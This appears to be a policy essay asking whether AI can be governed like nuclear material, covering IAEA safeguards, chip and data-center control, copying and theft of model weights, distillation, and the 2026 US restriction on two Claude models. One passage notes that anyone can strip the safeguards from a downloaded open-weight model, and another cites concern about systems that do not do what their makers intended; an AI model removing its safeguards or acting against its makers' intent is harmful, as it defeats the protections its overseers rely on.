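# Can AI Be Safeguarded Like Nuclear Material? Fissile Material, Copyable Models and the Control of Chips

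## How nuclear safeguards work and what an AI model is made of

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They cover nearly every country without nuclear weapons. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Researchers have since worked out in some detail how governments might monitor advanced AI development. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons program at the funder Longview Philanthropy, quotes the founders' statement in Asterisk magazine and warns that such analogies can quickly break down.

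How far the comparison between AI and nuclear material holds depends on what there is to control. A nuclear weapon needs a material that is scarce, heavy and radioactive. A trained AI model is a computer file, so people who want nuclear-style control of AI have mostly focused on the machines that produce and run it.

### Fissile material

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction and so fuel a weapon. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful form. That is too little for a weapon, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share, usually with gas centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upward, and weapon-grade uranium usually exceeds 90 percent, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and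 colleagues. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238, the other form of uranium in the fuel, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel.

Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that obtaining fissile material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, harder than designing or assembling one. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. But the civilian power industry uses the same substances. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make weapon material, so a world that wants nuclear power has to monitor the equipment rather than ban it.

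*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Safeguards cover only about 8 tonnes of the uranium, made up of everything in states without nuclear weapons and a French civilian stock. About 1,100 tonnes is in weapons or available for them. A larger share of the plutonium, 165 tonnes, is under safeguards or some other international monitoring. The safeguards system was designed to prevent new arsenals rather than police existing ones.

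### The treaty and the inspections

The legal basis for nuclear safeguards is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Member states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and agree to accept safeguards (Article III). In return, they keep access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise to negotiate toward disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, but it is under strain and recent review conferences have failed to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. North Korea left it and also built nuclear weapons.

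The bargain is openly unequal. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to have safeguards agreements, although the Arms Control Association notes that all five have signed voluntary ones that let the IAEA into selected civilian sites. During the negotiations, other governments feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and Baker reports that the nuclear powers' offer to accept some inspections was critical in easing that fear.

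When a state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the work that follows is largely bookkeeping backed by physical checks. The state declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites, and gives the IAEA their designs. Plant operators record how much material enters, leaves and remains, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories. Between visits the IAEA relies on cameras and on seals designed to show signs of tampering. If the seal on a store is intact and the footage shows nobody going in, inspectors can still rely on the last measurement.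 The aim is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time for others to react. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a weapon cannot be ruled out.

When the figures do not match, the agency asks the state to explain and measures again. If the state's information and explanations are inadequate, the IAEA says, it may request a special inspection. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council. In principle, the agency does not need proof that a state is building a bomb if it cannot verify that the state is not. Governments decide what happens next, since the treaty sets no penalties.

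These safeguards apply to places the state has declared. Routine inspections cover only agreed points inside those places, so a state could follow the rules at a declared plant while secretly building another elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden program, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which a state may sign in addition to its first safeguards agreement. The Protocol extends reporting to the fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, related research, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. It also lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They can also ask to wipe surfaces at undeclared places to collect stray particles of nuclear material.

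Signing is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even when a state has both, the agency is slow to reach its "broader conclusion", a finding that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. This requires some assurance that nothing is undeclared. According to a statement by the EU (2026) to the IAEA's board in June, 75 states had that finding. The agency was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force.

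### Safeguards and arms control

*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda with James McKeon (2026), separates two practices that people writing about AI often treat as one under the name "nuclear verification". IAEA safeguards check whether a state's civilian nuclear industry is really civilian. Arms-control verification checks whether states, usually rivals that already have nuclear weapons, are keeping to limits they have agreed with each other.

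Arms-control verification has no standard form. The first US-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles, in the 1970s, relied on satellites because Moscow rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, allowed much closer inspection. Each side posted 30 monitors to live beside a missile plant in the other's territory and check anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned item. Inspectors under these treaties mostly counted and measured missiles. They did not keep accounts of uranium, and the two sides dealt with each other directly rather than through an international agency.

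The distinction between safeguards and arms control affects what an AI agreement could borrow from the nuclear case. A scheme in which an outside body checks how companies in one country use their computing power resembles safeguards, and Panda observes that AI writers usually apply the IAEA model in this way. A deal between the United States and China to limit or slow their most advanced AI would be arms control, with each side worried about spies and unwilling to trust a third party with its security. Safeguards may also not fit the aims of AI policy. They are meant to check that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, whereas many AI safety experts, as Robichaud points out in Asterisk, worry just as much about a powerful civilian system that does not do what its makers intended. Under either model, Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacles to be political, as they have been in the nuclear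 case.

### The record

Baker reviews safeguards, US-Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear testing, and finds that the strongest widely used verification system in each area has had no known major failure. For safeguards, that system is a comprehensive agreement plus the Additional Protocol. For arms limits, it is the inspections under the INF Treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons, START I and New START. For test bans, it is a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations.

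The finding is weaker for some of these than for others. The sensor network has had real tests, and it detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear explosions. The one allegation of serious secret cheating under the missile inspections came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges US monitoring adequate in that case. The Additional Protocol, though, is "nearly untested", because no state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under such a protocol. The closest case is Iran, where inspectors sampled three suspect sites and found man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. The protocol has no known failures but also almost no known attempts to cheat, which may reflect deterrence or just a short record. Any program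 that stayed secret would also be missing from the record, although Baker argues that states that build weapons usually have reasons to let others know.

Safeguards were weaker under comprehensive agreements alone, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built undeclared facilities that those safeguards did not reveal to the IAEA. Yet Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb avoided the inspected plants, which suggests that inspections worked where they applied but covered too little. Inspections can also detect cheating without stopping it. The first IAEA inspections in North Korea revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but it still went on to build weapons.

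Since Baker wrote, safeguards have also faced a different problem, the loss of access to nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, the agency inspected only one site in Iran, an undamaged power plant. The agency had estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 274.8 kilograms in February 2025, a figure that Friess and colleagues cite, but it can no longer say where the material is. The inspectors were not deceived, and the gap was obvious from the first week, but safeguards depend on a state's consent, and the agency cannot locate the uranium just by knowing that it has lost access.

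### How developers make and run an AI model

An AI model is made from data, algorithms and computing power. The data for a language model is mostly text and computer code. The algorithms are the mathematical design of the model and the procedure for adjusting it. They spread through published papers, software and people's know-how.

Training is the computation that produces a working AI system. A model contains a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts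 more likely. At the end, the developer saves the weights as a file, and the model consists of that file and a fairly short program to run it.

Training a large AI model takes so much arithmetic that developers use AI chips, which are processors specialized for training and running models. These chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, a large run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 about 8,000 years, while 30,000 of them would finish in a little over three months. The chips must constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so developers usually put them close together in a data center, a building that supplies power, cooling and fast connections between machines.

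Inference is the computation that runs a trained model. Each time someone asks a question, chips load the weights and calculate the answer one fragment at a time. A company with many millions of users needs many chips for this, but one copy of even a large model can run on a few servers. The same chips can do both training and inference. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost.

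### Chips in place of uranium

Robichaud's Asterisk essay identifies computing power as the most likely AI equivalent of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because training is expensive and outsiders can locate and observe the server clusters it needs. Baker reaches a similar conclusion by elimination, since data and algorithms are harder to track than chips. The idea has also reached the computer-security trade press. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* presents computing power as a starting point because it leaves a footprint that states could measure.

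Baker's optimism depends on someone developing affordable ways to inspect chips that protect the owners' secrets, and on governments setting up a first, incomplete system whose powers can grow. Baker was also writing specifically about training models on thousands of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers deployment, for instance a rule that developers may release a powerful model widely only after an evaluation of its risks to international security. Such a rule has to keep applying to the model after training ends.

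That is harder than following plutonium. Plutonium goes into the bomb and stays there, so an inspector who can account for all of it has ruled out a plutonium bomb. Chips don't become part of the model they train. When training ends, they are still in their racks, free for other work, and the weights can be sent out of the building over a network. Can controlling chips and data centers still do for AI what controlling fissile material did for nuclear weapons?

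## Choosing what to control: the model, the chips or the data center

No agency can watch everything that goes into a weapon or an AI model, so the designers of a control system have to choose an item to track. Fissile material is suitable because it meets six conditions. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it, and few plants can produce it. Inspectors can measure how much there is, and its radiation helps them detect it. A government that has it can keep it from others. It also cannot be copied, so a country with ten kilograms of plutonium that wants twenty has to produce or obtain ten more.

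People who cannot get the item will use another route to the dangerous product if one exists. If thousands of firms make the item, there are too many producers to watch. Measurement lets inspectors notice when some is missing, and detection lets them find undeclared stocks. Monitoring becomes control only when someone can refuse to hand the item over. Copying undermines most of these conditions because counting every known copy does not reveal whether others exist.

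In AI, the candidates are the weights of the finished model, the algorithms and data behind it, the people who build it, the chips, and the data centers that house the chips. They compare with fissile material as follows:

| Candidate | Is the dangerous product impossible without it? | Do few producers make it? | Can inspectors count it? | Can inspectors detect it? | Can a holder deny it to others? | Is it impossible to copy? |
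|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes, by weight | Yes, by its radiation | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes, they are the product | Yes, for the most advanced models | No, copies may exist anywhere | No | Only while they stay secret | No |
| Algorithms | Yes | No | No | No | Only while they stay secret | No |
| Data | Yes | No | In part, but copies escape the count | No | Only while they stay private | No |
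| Skilled people | Yes | In part | Yes, but not their ability | In part | In part, within civil liberties | Yes, but they can teach others |
| AI chips | Yes, for the largest models | Yes | Yes | In large clusters, but hardly one by one | Yes, until the sale | Yes |
| Data centers | Yes, for the largest models | No | Yes | Usually, if they are large | In part, through permits and power supply | Yes |

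Nothing in AI matches fissile material on every condition, though chips come closest. People worry about the weights, and in June 2026 the United States briefly tried to control two models directly. It placed export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, which shut out foreign nationals inside and outside the country. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. A government can enforce an order like this while the developer keeps the weights and customers only send in questions, but it can't suspend access for someone who already has a copy of the weights. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that export controls on software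 and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

Algorithms have the same weakness. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Skilled people are scarce, but governments can do little to control them beyond granting or refusing visas and paying for training. Privacy and freedom of association rightly limit further control, and headcounts and citation scores don't measure what a researcher can do.

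### Bomb designs and the Nth Country Experiment

Nuclear control also had to deal with knowledge that people could copy. Even before the first nuclear test in July 1945, scientists in the American bomb program understood that no essential "secret" would stop other countries from building a weapon, as Panda recalls in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The relevant physics was already spreading, so governments concentrated on the material instead. This was easier because only two isotopes, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, are suitable for weapons in practice.

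In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a newcomer could get with published knowledge alone. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a weapon without access to classified information, and a third joined them the next year. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to records released by the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents.

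Nobody built the device, so the conclusion rests on expert judgment. Two reviewers wrote a critique, and the Nuclear Museum reports that some experts doubted the participants' confidence, but censors have removed most of the reasons from the public version. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, ranked the three participants in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Even if the design was as good as they believed, they still needed plutonium to build a bomb. The laboratory estimated that producing it would be the major expense, and the National Security Archive still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation.

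The nuclear experience is only partly encouraging for AI. It shows that a control system can survive the spread of knowledge if something else remains scarce. Algorithms are roughly comparable to a bomb design, but weights are not. Someone who steals a bomb design still faces the hardest step, obtaining the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has skipped the hardest step, training, and needs only enough chips to run them. Sastry and colleagues accept this as a significant limit on the comparison. They write that released weights would let a person with moderate machine-learning expertise avoid the huge cost of training, and they find no obvious nuclear parallel.

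### The case for chips

If weights are hard to control after training, the alternative is to control what developers need to produce them. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, make the fullest case for controlling computing power. They argue that it matters and that it is practical to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated.

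The computation used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Better chips account for only a small part of that growth, because the computation available per dollar doubled only every two years or more. Most of it came from developers buying more chips. They had good reason to, because researchers had found that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the amount of computation and *a* is a small positive number, provided that the model and its data grow too. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore reduces the error by about the same fraction. The relationship is less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. It supports the claim that the most capable general models need a great many chips, but not that every dangerous model does, since some specialized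 systems do impressive things with little computation.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which counted as an AI supercomputer when the paper appeared, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It needs a large building, a power supply and usually permits, all of which leave evidence. A single chip is much harder to detect because it is small and not radioactive, so border officials cannot find it as they might find nuclear material. Outsiders who can see a data center still have little idea which models it holds, and most data centers also do work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial site.

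An item is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because a person has to possess a chip or rent time on it to use it, and whoever possesses it can disconnect everyone else. Two users also cannot use the same computing capacity at the same moment, whereas any number of people can read the same research paper. Excludability gives a government a good deal of power before a sale, when it can order the manufacturer to refuse a buyer. After the sale, the buyer controls access and can keep out inspectors as well as other users.

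Chips are easy to quantify because they are separate objects with known specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed at which they exchange data. Someone who knows the number and type of chips a company has can estimate the largest model it could train in a given time. Chip supply is also more concentrated than any part of the nuclear supply chain. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

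Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI from controls, partly to protect privacy. They accept that some risky systems will therefore fall outside the rules, including specialized military ones that need little computing power.

### Chips as enrichment equipment

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, as Sastry and colleagues do in their main comparison. Mines and mills turn ore into a uranium concentrate, which plants then enrich to a low or high level. In the AI version, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison is inexact, since chips do the processing and the material they process is data. On that view, a chip is more like a centrifuge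 and a data center more like an enrichment plant.

The version in the footnote is better because chips, like centrifuges but unlike uranium, do not become part of the product. Chip control therefore covers only the equipment, while nuclear safeguards also cover the product. Inspectors who find uranium that a hidden plant enriched years ago can weigh it, seal it and, if the state agrees, have it removed. Inspectors who count every chip in a country learn what it could train from now on, but not which models it already has.

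In one respect, however, controlling chips gives a government more power than controlling centrifuges, because a model needs chips whenever it runs, whereas a finished bomb no longer needs centrifuges. Running models, known as inference, can also take more computation than training them. Google estimated that inference used 60 percent of the energy it spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work. Limiting chips therefore also limits how much a model can do after it has been trained.

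Chip limits would protect against some dangers more than others. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. If the figure is 32, a company with 320,000 chips can run ten thousand copies. Chip limits would seriously restrict a government that wanted to run thousands of AI hackers or weapons engineers at once. They would restrict a small group that wanted one copy to help it develop a pathogen much less, because the group could buy or rent the chips it needed without attracting attention.

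The comparison with enrichment also helps with the choice between controlling chips and data centers. Data centers are hard to move and usually hard to hide, but many firms can build them, and they need chips to train models. Chips can be counted and come from few factories, but they are easy to transport. Nuclear safeguards keep accounts of nuclear material and send inspectors to the plants that handle it. An AI scheme could similarly keep accounts of chips and inspect data centers, though the accounts would cover only the hardware.

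### Objections to the comparison

Several writers on nuclear policy and AI reject the comparison or accept little of it. Horowitz and Kahn do so in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), as do Klyman and Piliero in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Panda and Christopher David LaRoche make a related case in a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs. Supporters of chip control can reply to all of them that it requires a bottleneck, meaning something that developers need and governments can restrict, and that AI does not have to be like a bomb for this to exist. This reply answers some of their objections better than others.

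One objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same system could help scientists find a drug or help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They argue that nuclear technology has a clearer line between civilian and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium separation. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, since the same kind of centrifuge enriches uranium for ordinary reactors and for bombs. Chips are still a bottleneck for AI, because a model built to find drugs and one built to attack computer networks can both need thousands of them. But a government that restricts chips also restricts the useful work they would have done, and to block only the harmful uses it has to find out what the chips are doing.

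Horowitz and Kahn also argue that computing power is only one input among several, and that better algorithms and model designs can greatly improve performance. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda lists data quality, training methods and system architecture as other important inputs. But plutonium is also one input among several, and an input only has to be necessary, not sufficient, to be worth controlling. The more serious difficulty is that the number of chips needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, while physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. Panda makes a related objection that is harder to answer, which is that nobody can define a "significant quantity" of computing power as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Governments may therefore know that chips are a bottleneck they can restrict without knowing how much computing power is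 too much.

The value of AI also rises gradually. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its position, whereas AI is useful in proportion to how well it performs. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might change this. If they are right, an AI regime has no single event to prevent, and its success would be a matter of degree. But leaks would also do less damage. Smuggling enough plutonium for one bomb defeats the nuclear system, while a country that wants a million AI chips and receives a thousand smuggled ones has only a thousandth of what it wanted.

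The bottleneck may not last. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think chips don't meet this condition, because Nvidia chips are smuggled into China on a large scale and Chinese firms will probably learn to make their own eventually. Yet they accept that export controls give the country imposing them time before its competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that rules on computing power may delay others in getting a capability rather than stop them. The two groups disagree less about what chip control can do than about whether a delay is worth the effort. Horowitz and Kahn think that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better approaches, such as the international bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications.

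Private ownership also makes AI harder to control. Panda notes that states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs, whereas companies develop, make and distribute most computing power. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Governments would therefore struggle to control AI simply by agreeing to restrain themselves. Private ownership is less of a problem for a safeguards system, since nuclear safeguards already make a state answer for its plant operators' records. The chips are also less scattered than the companies that use them. Klyman and Piliero place more than two-thirds of the world's supply in the United States and China.

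Critics of the analogy do not always oppose monitoring. Panda and McKeon tease AI researchers about their nuclear comparisons but call their technical work on verification sorely needed. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that countries have more urgent work to do governing AI at home before they try to build international frameworks. A government could begin without a treaty by requiring reports from its own data centers.

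The bottleneck reply is weakest against copying. Panda and LaRoche, quoted in Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Klyman and Piliero agree that governments can control computing power, but think it nearly impossible to stop a finished model from spreading or being misused. When they wrote, many models just one generation behind the most advanced were already free to download. Horowitz and Kahn add that if models like these are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. Chip control would then cover only dangers that first appear in the newest and largest models, and only until someone releases or steals a comparable model. After that, it cannot get the file back, though it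 can still limit how many copies people run.

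## Keeping a trained model from being copied

Inspectors check whether nuclear material is missing, but each state protects its own with armed guards, fences and locked stores. International guidelines grade the protection by the type and amount of material. Two kilograms of separated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing five kilograms of uranium-235, puts a store in the top category. Smaller amounts get lighter protection, since a thief would have to rob several stores to collect enough for a bomb.

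A company can use some of these methods to protect a model's weights, such as locked rooms and background checks on staff. Others work badly for a file because they assume that a theft leaves something missing, and a thief can copy a file without removing the original.

### Nuclear security applied to a file

A vault protects plutonium well because plutonium can sit untouched for years. A model's weights are useful only when loaded onto chips, so a company with millions of customers keeps copies in the memory of many machines, often in several data centers. Each complete copy is worth as much to a thief as the original, so the model is only as safe as its least protected copy.

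Workers leaving a nuclear plant walk through radiation detectors, which plutonium sets off easily. Highly enriched uranium radiates more weakly, and a thief could shield it with lead, so plants add metal detectors to find the shielding. Model weights emit no radiation. A company can monitor the data leaving its network, but the most dependable sign of theft is the volume of that data.

Stocktaking is the next defense, and it has failed before. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to pass as ordinary processing losses. Police found the uranium by chance, though more exact measurement would have revealed the loss. Stocktaking can't detect a copied model, because copying leaves the original file unchanged and none of the company's own copies are missing. The only evidence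 is in the records of who opened the file and what left the network, if the company kept good records and the thief did not alter them.

When police recover stolen uranium, the smugglers no longer have it, even if some of them escape arrest. In December 1994, for example, Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. Police who seize a drive with stolen weights can confirm which model it holds, and a hidden mark in the file might identify whose copy leaked. But they cannot tell from the drive whether the thief made another copy, and deleting the file in front of witnesses would not show that either.

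States can also make surplus material harmless. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia blended 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons program with much less enriched uranium and sold the result as fuel for American power stations. Turning the fuel back into weapon material would require an enrichment plant. The nearest AI equivalent is training a model to refuse dangerous requests or removing a dangerous skill from it. This produces a new file and leaves the original model unchanged. It is also easier to reverse than blending. Anyone may download an open-weight model and can then remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

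Failures of nuclear security usually leave evidence, such as a broken seal or a shortfall at the next inventory. The theft of a model may go unnoticed until the model appears on the internet, and a government that wanted to use it quietly would have no reason to publish it.

### How far chips limit a copied model

For illustration, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

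The chips running the model have to hold all its weights in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 12.5 chips and need at least 13. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and servers commonly hold eight chips, so 16 chips per copy is a reasonable estimate. A site with 10,000 such chips could run 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 copies at once. Each copy can work on many requests at the same time, so the site could serve far more than 625 people.

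Real models can be larger. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July 2026, and the investor Tunguz gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. Under the same assumptions, the two models compare as follows:

| | Illustrative model | Model the size of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| File size at one byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 2.8 terabytes |
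| Transfer time at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Fewest 80-gigabyte chips that hold the weights | 13 | 35 |
| Chips in whole eight-chip servers | 16 | 40 |
| Copies that 10,000 chips can run | 625 | 250 |

The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Storing each weight in half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, would halve the file size and the number of chips needed. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number of chips further. But making the model nearly three times larger would add only 24 minutes to the transfer and require only three more servers.

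Controlling chips can limit how many copies of a model run, but it doesn't control who has a copy. The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe apply only to uses of thousands of chips for several months, a scale they chose partly to avoid affecting smaller users. A stolen copy running on 16 chips would be far below that scale. Locks built into chips might one day stop unauthorized models from running, but only on the chips that have them.

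### How AI capabilities have spread

Most of the spread of trained models so far has been deliberate. Developers publish open-weight models to attract users, and Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the spread is harder to stop because companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

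The gap is probably longer in hacking and other computer-security skills. The British government's AI testing institute put it at four to seven months, in an analysis Semafor reported in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model. If that lag holds, an open-weight model will match the closed models of June 2026 in these skills around the end of the year.

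Better security would not necessarily lengthen the lag between one developer's model and another's that matches it, because the second developer can catch up using its own chips and researchers, without copying anything. Even if a company guarded its weights perfectly, a rival could release an open-weight model with similar abilities a few months later. Security can, however, prevent the company from losing that few months' lead through theft.

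Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can fix a fault in the model's safeguards for every user at once. A company that has published the weights can issue a better version, but people can keep using the old one. The harm from an old model may shrink as defenders repair the software flaws it can find and as newer models overtake it, but the biological information it can provide remains as useful to someone trying to make a pathogen as it was on the day of release.

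Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, spreads capabilities without moving any weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University collected 52,000 examples of instructions and answers from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model called Alpaca, all for less than $600. Alpaca behaved much like the original on simple instructions but was much weaker overall. Distillation passes on only what the answers show, and it requires a reasonably good starting model and chips to train it on. Developers worry more about larger efforts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities through systematic questioning.

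The model that the Stanford team started from had leaked. Meta had offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies continued to circulate. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed a similar leak, which it blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are better evidence of the risks of sharing a model than of how well companies guard models they don't share.

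Theft from inside a company can take a long time to discover. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. They alleged that the copying began in May 2022, and Google did not discover it until about a year and a half later. The files did not include a model's weights, but copying them left Google's originals in place, as copying weights would. Any list of known thefts is probably incomplete, because a theft is harder to notice when nothing goes missing.

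### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, grades protection by the attacker it should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
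| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND grades a company by who might attack it, whereas nuclear guidelines grade a store by its contents. RAND's approach suits a model file better because every copy is equally valuable. RAND recommends measures such as keeping the weights on fewer machines, giving fewer employees access, and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. In 2024, it judged that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require government help.

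Limiting outbound data makes a large model slow to steal. Suppose a company allows only 10 megabits a second to leave the machines that hold the one-terabyte model in the calculation above. Copying the whole file out would then take just over nine days instead of 13 minutes. Customers would hardly notice, because text takes up little space. At five kilobytes an answer, the same connection could carry 250 answers a second. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound traffic in this way.

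The limit gives a company time to notice a theft and stop it, so it is of little use unless someone is watching. It does not apply to a drive that an employee carries out of the building, so companies also need the physical measures that nuclear plants use. None of these defenses prevents paying customers from distilling the model, because distillation uses the answers the model is meant to provide.

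### The June 2026 restriction on Claude

The United States briefly restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in an attempt to control who could use a model whose weights had stayed with the developer. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

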